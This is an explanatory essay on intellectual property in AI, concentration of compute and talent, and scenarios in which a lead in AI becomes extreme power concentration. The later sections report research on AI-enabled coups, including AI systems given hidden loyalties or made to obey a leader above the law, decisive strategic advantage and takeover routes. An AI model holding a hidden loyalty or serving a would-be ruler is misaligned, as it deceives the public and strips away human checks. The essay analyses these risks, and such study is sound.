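Copyright protects novelists more than AI developers, since a novelist owns her sentences and a developer probably doesn't own the sentences its model writes. Developers have a stronger claim in contract, because many distillers have broken a promise to them. But a developer could demand that promise before letting anyone use its model, whereas a novelist whose book turned up on a pirate site had no chance to demand one. The ROSS ruling also helps developers by analogy, since a company that distils a chatbot to build another is a direct competitor, as ROSS was. The analogy is limited, though, because ROSS lost over material that copyright protected.

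The judge in *Bartz* treated learning from a book and stealing the copy as separate acts. By that standard, developers can fairly object to fake accounts, just as authors objected to piracy. They can also sue customers who break their contracts. But developers who think it was fair to learn from books can't consistently call it theft when a paying customer learns from a model's answers.

Philosophical arguments about labour raise a similar difficulty for developers. If labour gives people a claim to what they produce, the developers' work on a model counts, but so does the work of everyone who wrote its training data. Defenders of intellectual property usually answer the social-product argument by saying that people who freely share their ideas can't charge for them later. That would excuse developers from paying for ideas in freely published work, but it would also excuse distillers from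 paying again for ideas in answers the developer has already sold them. This defence doesn't cover pirated books, because their authors never gave them away.

Locke's proviso, that taking something must leave others no worse off, is harder to apply. A translator whose work helped train a model may lose customers to it. But she loses them because people can use the model, and publishing the weights would only make it easier to use. The proviso may support a claim for compensation, but it gives her no reason to object to the developer's exclusive control of the weights. On Moore's reading, a legal ban on distillation might also satisfy the proviso, because nobody had the model's answers before the developer built it. Such a ban would still stop people from using their own computers to apply what they had learned, and developers would need to justify that loss of liberty, as patent holders do.

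### Credit for a theorem and access to its discoverer

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether their solutions always stay smooth. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the equations can "blow up", giving infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*

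The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the previous two months, and the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

This dispute is about credit. A computer has checked the proof, but the check doesn't show where the idea came from. If OpenAI's agents thought of the method on their own, both groups discovered it, just as Newton and Leibniz both discovered the calculus. If someone at OpenAI heard that the method was promising and pointed the agents toward it, then Buckmaster and Alpöge deserve credit for the idea, even though they didn't write OpenAI's proof, because knowing which approach works can save years. OpenAI presumably holds the best evidence, such as the instructions it gave its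 agents, so outsiders have little chance of settling the question.

Nobody owns the theorem, whoever deserves credit for it. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that solutions to the equations can blow up with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* They would not have needed permission to use OpenAI's result in their proof.

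OpenAI may not own even the wording of the proofs its models write. American copyright requires a human author, so if a model wrote a paper by itself, anyone in the United States is free to reprint it. A mathematician who wrote up the same proof would hold copyright in the text.

OpenAI alone had access to the model that wrote its next batch of proofs. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by this unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Any mathematician could read, teach and build on the manuscripts, but OpenAI chose which problems the model worked on,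 and outside mathematicians could not add their own.

Publication at least gave everyone the results. A company that makes a commercial discovery doesn't have to publish it. If an unreleased model found a cheaper way to make fertiliser, its developer could keep the process as a trade secret or apply for a patent. But American patents require a human inventor, so the process might not qualify if the staff had contributed only a general request. That would give the company another reason to keep it secret. Rivals would be free to discover the process for themselves, but it might take them years without a comparable system.

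## Why does AI capability stay in few hands when knowledge spreads?

Anyone may use a method from a published AI paper or download the weights of an open-weight model. But to do as much with AI as OpenAI or Google, a newcomer would also need hundreds of thousands of chips, engineers who can keep them working together, and tens of billions of dollars, none of which can be copied like a file.

### Six ingredients

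| Ingredient | Rival? | What keeps others from it | How fast it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | No | Almost nothing, apart from some patents | On the day of publication |
| Know-how | Yes | The practice it takes to learn, high pay and secrecy agreements | Whenever staff change employers |
| Weights | No | Secrecy and guarded servers | Not at all until someone steals or publishes them, then within hours |
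| Data | No | Secrecy and contracts, plus copyright in some of it | Web pages are already public, but private records leak slowly |
| Compute | Yes | Scarcity, price and export law | It doesn't leak, though owners rent it out and smugglers move some chips |
| Money | Yes | The choices of investors and lenders | It doesn't leak |

Published ideas spread fastest. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the next year. Developers have since become more secretive about how they train their best models, so a newcomer can read about the general method but not the many adjustments that make it work well.

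Training data is partly public too, since much of the text comes from the web. But only the developer sees what customers ask its chatbot and which answers they reject. A company with a billion users collects far more of this data than a newcomer can.

### Who holds the chips

Chip production is the most concentrated part of the industry. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, but export controls stop Chinese factories from buying ASML's most advanced machines.

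Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and gets about three quarters of it from chips it designed itself. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out chips smuggled into China, so the Chinese share is probably somewhat larger than estimated.

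Some leading AI developers own hardly any chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The next table gives these estimates in units of the computing power of a million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Compute in use | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
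| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 | Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 | Mostly Meta's own |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 | 0.6–0.7 | Mostly its own |

These add up to about 6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million AI chips were working worldwide at that time, so the five developers probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran smaller developers' models or the software that selects what people see on sites such as Instagram.

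The leading developers could take a much larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the total, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80 per cent within five. Epoch AI offers this only as an illustration, and doubts that chip production can keep growing so fast unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

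The companies that own the chips are spending heavily to get more. In 2026, Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at $720–740 billion. The same four spent $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). Some of the increase buys no extra computing power because prices have risen, and Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to higher memory chip prices.

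The concentration is even greater by country. The United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models, as Poleg shows in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models come mainly from Chinese developers. They trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests.

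Estimates of open-weight models' lag in particular skills vary. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in hacking and about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

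The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably better evidence.

A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability if the best models have just improved a lot. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot was about to release with open weights. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged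 76.2 per cent. That April, two closed American models had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

But a model that is months behind can still do a great deal. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users.

### Other ways capability spreads

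Catching up takes much less compute than leading. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 86 times as many calculations as training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released six months later. The two models score almost the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, the difference is still large. Later developers can use better methods that others have published, and some also train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, which is called distillation.

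Prices are falling as well. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both models always solved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another comparison, an older Claude model cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models of a year earlier.

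Engineers who change jobs take their know-how with them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and California, where many AI companies are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A departing engineer remembers methods that her old employer never published. Trade secret law forbids her to pass them on, but it is hard to prove that she skipped an experiment because she had already seen it fail.

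When researchers change employers, their know-how mostly spreads among companies that can afford to bid for it. When Meta wanted to catch up in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised them as much compute as any rival had. A university could not have matched either offer.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't provide the chips to run it. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that Moonshot was planning to give away the weights at the same time. Other companies could then run K3 on their own chips, which would let more people use it, but only if those companies had chips to spare.

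### Fixed costs and reserved supply

An AI developer pays for research and training once, however many customers it has, just as the manufacturer in Romer's disk-drive example pays once for the design. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. About half of its 2025 compute went to research and training. If the split stays the same, research and training will use $25 billion of the 2026 spending, or $25 for each of OpenAI's billion or so users. A competitor with 50 million users would have to recover $500 from each to match that spending.

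Following costs much less than leading, so a competitor might not need to match the leader's spending. But a company that follows sells last year's abilities, so customers who want the best model pay the leader, which can spend that revenue on its next model.

Large buyers also reserve chips and data centres long before they need them. According to *Big Tech Companies Allocate $3 Trillion to AI Spending* (2026), an article in the Saudi business daily *Al-Eqtisadiah*, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent, Alphabet, have committed more than $3 trillion to leases, buildings, energy and equipment over the coming years. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of one data centre and all of another, xAI's Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent between the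 start of that year and May. Epoch AI thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI is the most likely cause. A small developer without a long contract has to pay the higher price or wait.

The market for rented computing power also helps competition, because without it Anthropic and OpenAI could hardly have challenged Google. But both companies depend on cloud providers that build their own AI models.

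### After a crash

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that if AI investment collapses, dominant companies could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. He compares this to the collapse of the American railroads. In the financial panic of 1893 and the depression that followed, railroads with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan then merged many of them into a few large systems.

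Developers that rely on outside investors would be in the most danger if funding stopped. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have profits from other businesses, and they could buy a failing developer's weights and hire its staff, or take back the chips it had been renting. They would also be at risk, because building data centres now consumes most of their operating profits. A crash might also help newcomers by making chips cheap, as the telecoms crash of 2001 left cheap fibre-optic cable for later internet companies. However, AI chips become outdated within several years, so newcomers would have to raise money quickly, soon after investors had lost a lot of it.

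### Models that only their developers can use

Most published comparisons cover models that outsiders can test. A company may use a stronger model internally for months before it sells access, or may never sell it. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came from a model that no outside mathematician could use. Epoch AI's index lists an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind but gives it no score.

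A developer may hold a model back because it is still testing the model's safety, doesn't have enough chips to serve customers, or wants to keep the model's abilities to itself. Because the lag is measured from release, any such delay makes the measured lag shorter than the real one. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The published lag is four months, but the company has had the ability for seven. During the first three, nobody outside the company could build on the model or distil it.

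Keeping a model secret also makes a company's lead harder to measure. Competitors can estimate how many chips the company has from its electricity use and financial reports, but not how good its unreleased model is. The companies with the most compute gain most from keeping a model in-house, since they can run many copies of it on their own research.

### American controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It relaxed some of the controls in January 2026, when officials began to review case by case some applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, instead of presuming that they would refuse, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. But on 31 May the Commerce Department confirmed that Chinese-owned companies need a licence to receive advanced chips wherever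 they are located, as the law firm analysis *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

A Chinese developer could still rent computing time from a foreign-owned data centre in, for example, Malaysia, without receiving a chip. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also covers data centres that start supplying such companies after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts systems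 that recommend products or social media posts.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units on the government's scale of processing power. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s at one data centre or a linked group of them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using more than 2,000 times that much computing power.

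BIS intends the rule to hinder Chinese developers in training advanced models on American chips, and it could slow them down. Moonshot, which ran short of computing capacity in July, would find it harder to rent more abroad. However, BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and Chinese companies can buy more chips from Huawei.

Since Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, the rule might also lengthen the lag for people outside China who depend on them. An American start-up that builds its product on Kimi would then have to wait longer for the next version.

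The same rule formally repealed the January 2025 export control on model weights, so American policy towards China relies mainly on controlling chips, much as nuclear controls came to rely on restricting uranium and plutonium.

### How close is anyone to holding it all?

No single company was close to holding all the most advanced AI capability in 2026. In May, the best OpenAI model scored 159 on Epoch AI's index, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. The margins of error overlap, so even the order is uncertain. Google had led the index in November 2025, OpenAI in December, Google again in late February 2026, and OpenAI again in March. OpenAI, which probably used the most compute of any developer, had only about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working compute.

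Concentration in one country is much closer. All four of those developers are American, and so are the companies that own most of the world's AI chips. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 152. If the American government took control of the leading developers, it would hold most of the world's best AI, though Chinese developers would still be only months behind on most published tests. The government already has some power over the American developers, as its June export order on two models showed.

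The United States still depends on other countries for its chips. If TSMC's factories stopped, American developers could keep using their existing chips, but they would struggle to get enough new ones. ASML has even less competition than TSMC. Neither company could use its position to take over AI, because it would still need the weights and the engineers, but either could slow down everyone who has them.

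## How could one firm or state turn a lead in AI into power over everyone else?

The leading AI companies were only months apart in 2026. In most industries, a lead of a few months brings some extra sales and then disappears. Some researchers think a small lead in AI could instead become very large, because AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces better ones. They argue that the company or government in front could then overpower the courts, armies and rivals that would normally restrain it.

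### How much concentration is extreme?

Power is already unequal. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1 per cent.

People who worry about AI and power have a much more lopsided distribution of power in mind. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets three conditions for it. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire great power, they must use it to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that earned half the world's profits but still obeyed the courts would meet only the first condition. A regime that used AI to crush all opposition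 but fell ten years later would not meet the third.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead big enough to dominate all rivals. Bostrom argued that the chance of anyone gaining such an advantage depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a period called the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts a few weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second one starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together, and perhaps none will get far ahead. A project with a decisive strategic advantage might choose not to dominate others, so the advantage alone does not meet the second or third of Stead and Hobbs's conditions.

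### A three-month lead

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same gap in time becomes a much larger gap in ability.

A small lead can grow if the leader's research speeds up. Suppose company B is three months behind company A. If both do research at the ordinary pace, A stays three months ahead. If A's research runs twice as fast, A makes six months of ordinary progress in the three months B needs to reach A's starting point. If it runs ten times as fast, A makes thirty months of progress in that time.

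The next table shows the last case. A's research becomes ten times as fast on 1 January, and B's does the same on 1 April, when B reaches the stage A had reached on 1 January. The figures measure progress in months at the ordinary pace, counted from A's position on 1 January.

| Date | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 April | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 July | 60 | 30 | 30 |

In July, B is thirty months of progress behind A but only three months behind on the calendar, because it has just reached the level A reached in April. If A speeds up again and B always follows three months later, the gap in ability keeps growing. If research then becomes harder and both companies fall back to the ordinary pace, that gap shrinks back to three months of progress. A therefore has a limited time to do something that B can't copy or stop.

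Cotra thinks a company might be able to turn a lead in AI into power over everyone else. People will need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to find and fix security flaws before attackers can exploit them. If one company's AI were far better than everyone else's, only that company's AI could protect people from it. The police and the armed forces would then have to rely on that company.

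A company with a lead in AI could train its AI to obey the company and then sell it to the government, which would be like staffing the government with foreign agents. Or it could keep its best AI for itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten even the American military. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead at the right moment would soon have vastly more powerful AI than its competitors. She also considers the weapons scenario plausible, but gives no probability for either.

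### How much faster is research already?

Cotra's argument depends on the speed of research, which METR has tried to measure at Anthropic. A small team worked there for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times.

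The estimate relies largely on an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, equivalent to roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

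METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers are confident faster growth in training compute does not explain it. They think other factors probably contributed more in late 2025.

At twice the ordinary pace, a three-month lead is worth six months of progress, far less than the thirty in the table. METR studied only Anthropic, so its estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic is getting further ahead of OpenAI and Google, which may have sped up just as much. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, where a computer or a marker can check the answer, whereas nobody can check in that way whether a plan to outmanoeuvre a government would work.

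Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Knowledge of how to accelerate research is non-rival, so Anthropic would still have it after publishing, but it could lose its lead.

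People who read METR's findings disagreed about how alarming they were. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. A company meets it if its models improve, or are expected by the company to improve, at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI plausibly explains the difference. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who did not work on the METR study, concluded that Anthropic had crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration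 based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

It is harder to say whether research will get much faster still. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An "intelligence explosion" is a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still. In November 2026 the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo debated how likely such a loop was to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

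### Seizing a country with few supporters

Even a very large lead in AI does not by itself give a firm or state power over others. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group might take over a country, even an established democracy, using AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

Davidson and his co-authors start from the premise that rulers have always needed other people. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A coup attempt by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. The paper describes three ways AI could remove this check on rulers.

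**AI loyal to one leader.** Whoever trains an AI system can influence whose orders it follows. A head of state could demand military and government systems that put the leader's commands above the law. If those systems had replaced most soldiers and officials, few people would be left to refuse an unlawful order. Strikes would also be much less effective if AI could do the strikers' work. Militaries have good reason to be careful, but an arms race could push them to deploy AI systems before they had proper safeguards.

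An AI system might have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the public while actually serving one person or group. Davidson and his co-authors think the greatest risk comes from the leaders of AI companies, especially if AI has already replaced most of their employees. A chief executive could then tell the company's AI workforce to build such a loyalty into the next generation of systems, and no other human would need to know. Governments and other customers who later bought those systems would also get the hidden loyalty.

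A few senior people in a company or government might have exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking. They could use it to gradually build up their power until they were able to stage a coup.

A lead in AI matters more in some of these cases than in others. A president who controls an automated army could stage a coup even if every other country had equally good AI, because the people who would normally resist are in the president's own country. A lead matters more for exclusive access, which a developer gets when it is far ahead and keeps its best model to itself. 80,000 Hours points out that a lead also helps to hide an AI system's loyalties, since outside inspectors with weaker AI would find them harder to detect.

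Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, which is somewhat reassuring. But some coups elsewhere succeeded with only a few battalions, whose leaders persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene and so did not have to defeat it.

A coup in one country would also leave its leader far from controlling the world. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a post that introduced the report, Davidson and colleagues argued that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country led in AI. They did not work out the later stages in as much detail, because the report is mainly about seizing a single country.

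### A world government that nobody planned

The research organisation Forethought, which published the work on coups, has also described how a lead could produce world domination without any coup. The argument in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. It runs as follows:

1. The first project to build AGI has to decide whose instructions the AI will follow. If the training works as intended, the project's governing board will by default control the AI and whatever systems that AI goes on to build.
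2. If there is a large enough intelligence explosion, the project soon has superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.
3. Unless others check it quickly, the project then has a decisive strategic advantage.
4. At that point the project determines what happens next for the whole world.

The board might publish the model or give the weights to elected leaders, but that would be its own choice. If it had to decide whether to let another country build a superintelligence too, it would be making one of the most important decisions about that country's future without anyone there having a vote.

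Forethought suggests that such a project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. It calls this speculative and describes the note as work in progress on a topic it doesn't plan to pursue. The project's power would depend on how fast its AI improved, how long the rapid progress lasted and how much it could achieve without outside suppliers. A project that needed new chips from another country every month would be much easier to restrain than one that could continue with the chips it already had.

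Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a government project to end up in this position. The company's own government starts with far more physical force, can watch what the company does, and can take it over once the danger becomes clear.

### Putting numbers on it

In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter published *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by an author who posts as nonplus (2026). The piece estimates how likely each route is and puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent.

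That figure applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. Someone who thought there was only an even chance of both, and that the risk was otherwise negligible, would put the overall risk at about 12 per cent. The estimate doesn't cover the separate danger of AI systems escaping human control altogether.

Routes involving national leaders account for most of the 23 per cent. In one of the two most likely routes, an autocracy gets ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy allies with a leading AI company. Routes led by the heads of AI companies add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because a company would have to overcome its own government.

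These numbers are largely judgement. The author combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates, and the ranges around the results are wide. Breaking a large guess into smaller ones can expose a mistake in the reasoning and helps readers see which assumption they disagree with, but it doesn't provide evidence about events that have no precedent.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a larger group of experts about a shorter period, the next five years. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. They rated the expected severity of power centralization at 3.47 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Only three risks scored higher, all at 3.49, so the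 order among the top four means very little.

On average, the experts gave power centralization an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, and an 11 per cent chance if they took practical, affordable precautions. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5 per cent included power centralization, second to the 26.8 per cent who included weapons and cyberattacks.

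The 18 per cent covers more than the chance that somebody takes over the world by 2030. The category the experts rated also includes growing inequality and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe could mean the collapse of democracy worldwide, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The survey shows that many people who work on AI worry about concentrated power, not only the few researchers who write about coups, but it is weak evidence of how likely a takeover is.

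### Would a government stop its own company?

Every route from a small lead to lasting control of the world has several steps, and each could fail. For a company, the most obvious obstacle is its own government, which could seize its data centers, cut off their electricity or arrest its executives. In June 2026 the American government needed only an export order to interfere with access to two leading models.

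But a government has to notice the danger in time. A company that keeps its best model in-house doesn't have to show outsiders what the model can do. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR needed eleven weeks there to reach an uncertain estimate. In the example with companies A and B, that is nearly all of A's lead. A government could demand evidence and might move much faster, but its officials would still need to understand what they found. If the armed forces already depended on the company's AI, taking over the company would also be risky for the government.

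A government takeover of the leading company would not spread power more widely, because the head of government would then command both the army and the best AI, and the main check on the company would be gone. The possibility of a takeover therefore answers fears of a ruling company much better than fears of a ruling state. Legislatures, courts and elections can still restrain a state where these exist, but an automated army or civil service would weaken all three.

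### Would rivals let the leader get away?

Rivals have so far caught up quickly, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. 80,000 Hours notes that an intelligence explosion might not happen, or might stall and let slower developers catch up.

A rival could also steal the leader's weights and gain overnight all the progress they contain. With A thirty months ahead, the theft would yield ten times as much progress as when A was three months ahead at the ordinary pace. A larger lead therefore gives rivals a stronger reason to steal the weights, though they would still need enough chips to run the model.

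Forethought thinks other countries might also threaten war, or threaten to withhold parts that chip factories need, unless the leader shared its weights. The Netherlands, where ASML makes its machines, could in principle make the second threat. That threat would work only if the leader believed it and could not achieve its aims with the chips it already owned. Some rivals might even bomb the leading project's data centres if they thought they were about to lose their independence permanently. This would preserve the balance of power, but it would also mean a war between major powers.

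### Factories take time

Thirty months of progress in AI does not bring equal progress in everything else. An AI system might design a better drone in an afternoon, but somebody still has to build the factory, obtain the metals and test the drone in bad weather.

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Cotra suggests judging the speed of a takeoff by its effect on physical technology such as batteries, materials and robots. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in one calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. If the answer is two, a company with a three-month lead gains only six months in weapons technology, hardly enough to defeat the American military. If the answer is fifty, the same lead is worth more than twelve years. Cotra suspects that many people who aren't very worried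 expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world.

In a separate report on automated AI research, Forethought argues that developers could improve their methods, data and model designs without manufacturing anything new, and could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments, so they might spend much of their time waiting for results.

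Physical limits also matter more for some routes to power than for others. A company that planned to build an army would need mines, factories and time. Hacking and persuasion need mainly computers, and someone who gained control of an army's existing robots would not have to build any. Slow manufacturing therefore protects better against the rise of a new military power than against a coup within an existing one.

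### Would a lead have to end in catastrophe?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. For example, METR's estimate is evidence that AI is speeding up research at one company, but not that the company could defeat a government or would want to.

Suppose that to gain power over everyone else, a company would have to pull far ahead in AI, escape its government's control, hold off its rivals and then entrench its rule, and that each step has an even chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance of all four is about 6 per cent. But they are probably not independent, because AI good enough to outwit a government would also help against rivals. In the extreme case where success at the first step guaranteed success at the others, the chance would be 50 per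 cent. People who agree on the odds of each step taken alone may therefore still disagree widely about the overall risk.

The holder of a decisive lead might also decline to use it, or fail to make its power last. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and it didn't conquer the world. It had only about ten bombs at the end of 1946, and many Americans would have opposed another war. Even with more bombs, ruling the world would have taken millions of willing people to collect taxes, censor newspapers and watch residents. Advanced AI might do much of that work, so a company or country that led in AI might not face the same limits.

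## What happens to the people who are shut out?

People who don't control the most advanced AI can lose out even if nobody uses it to seize power. They may be unable to use it, get little of the wealth it produces, or have no say in decisions about it that affect them.

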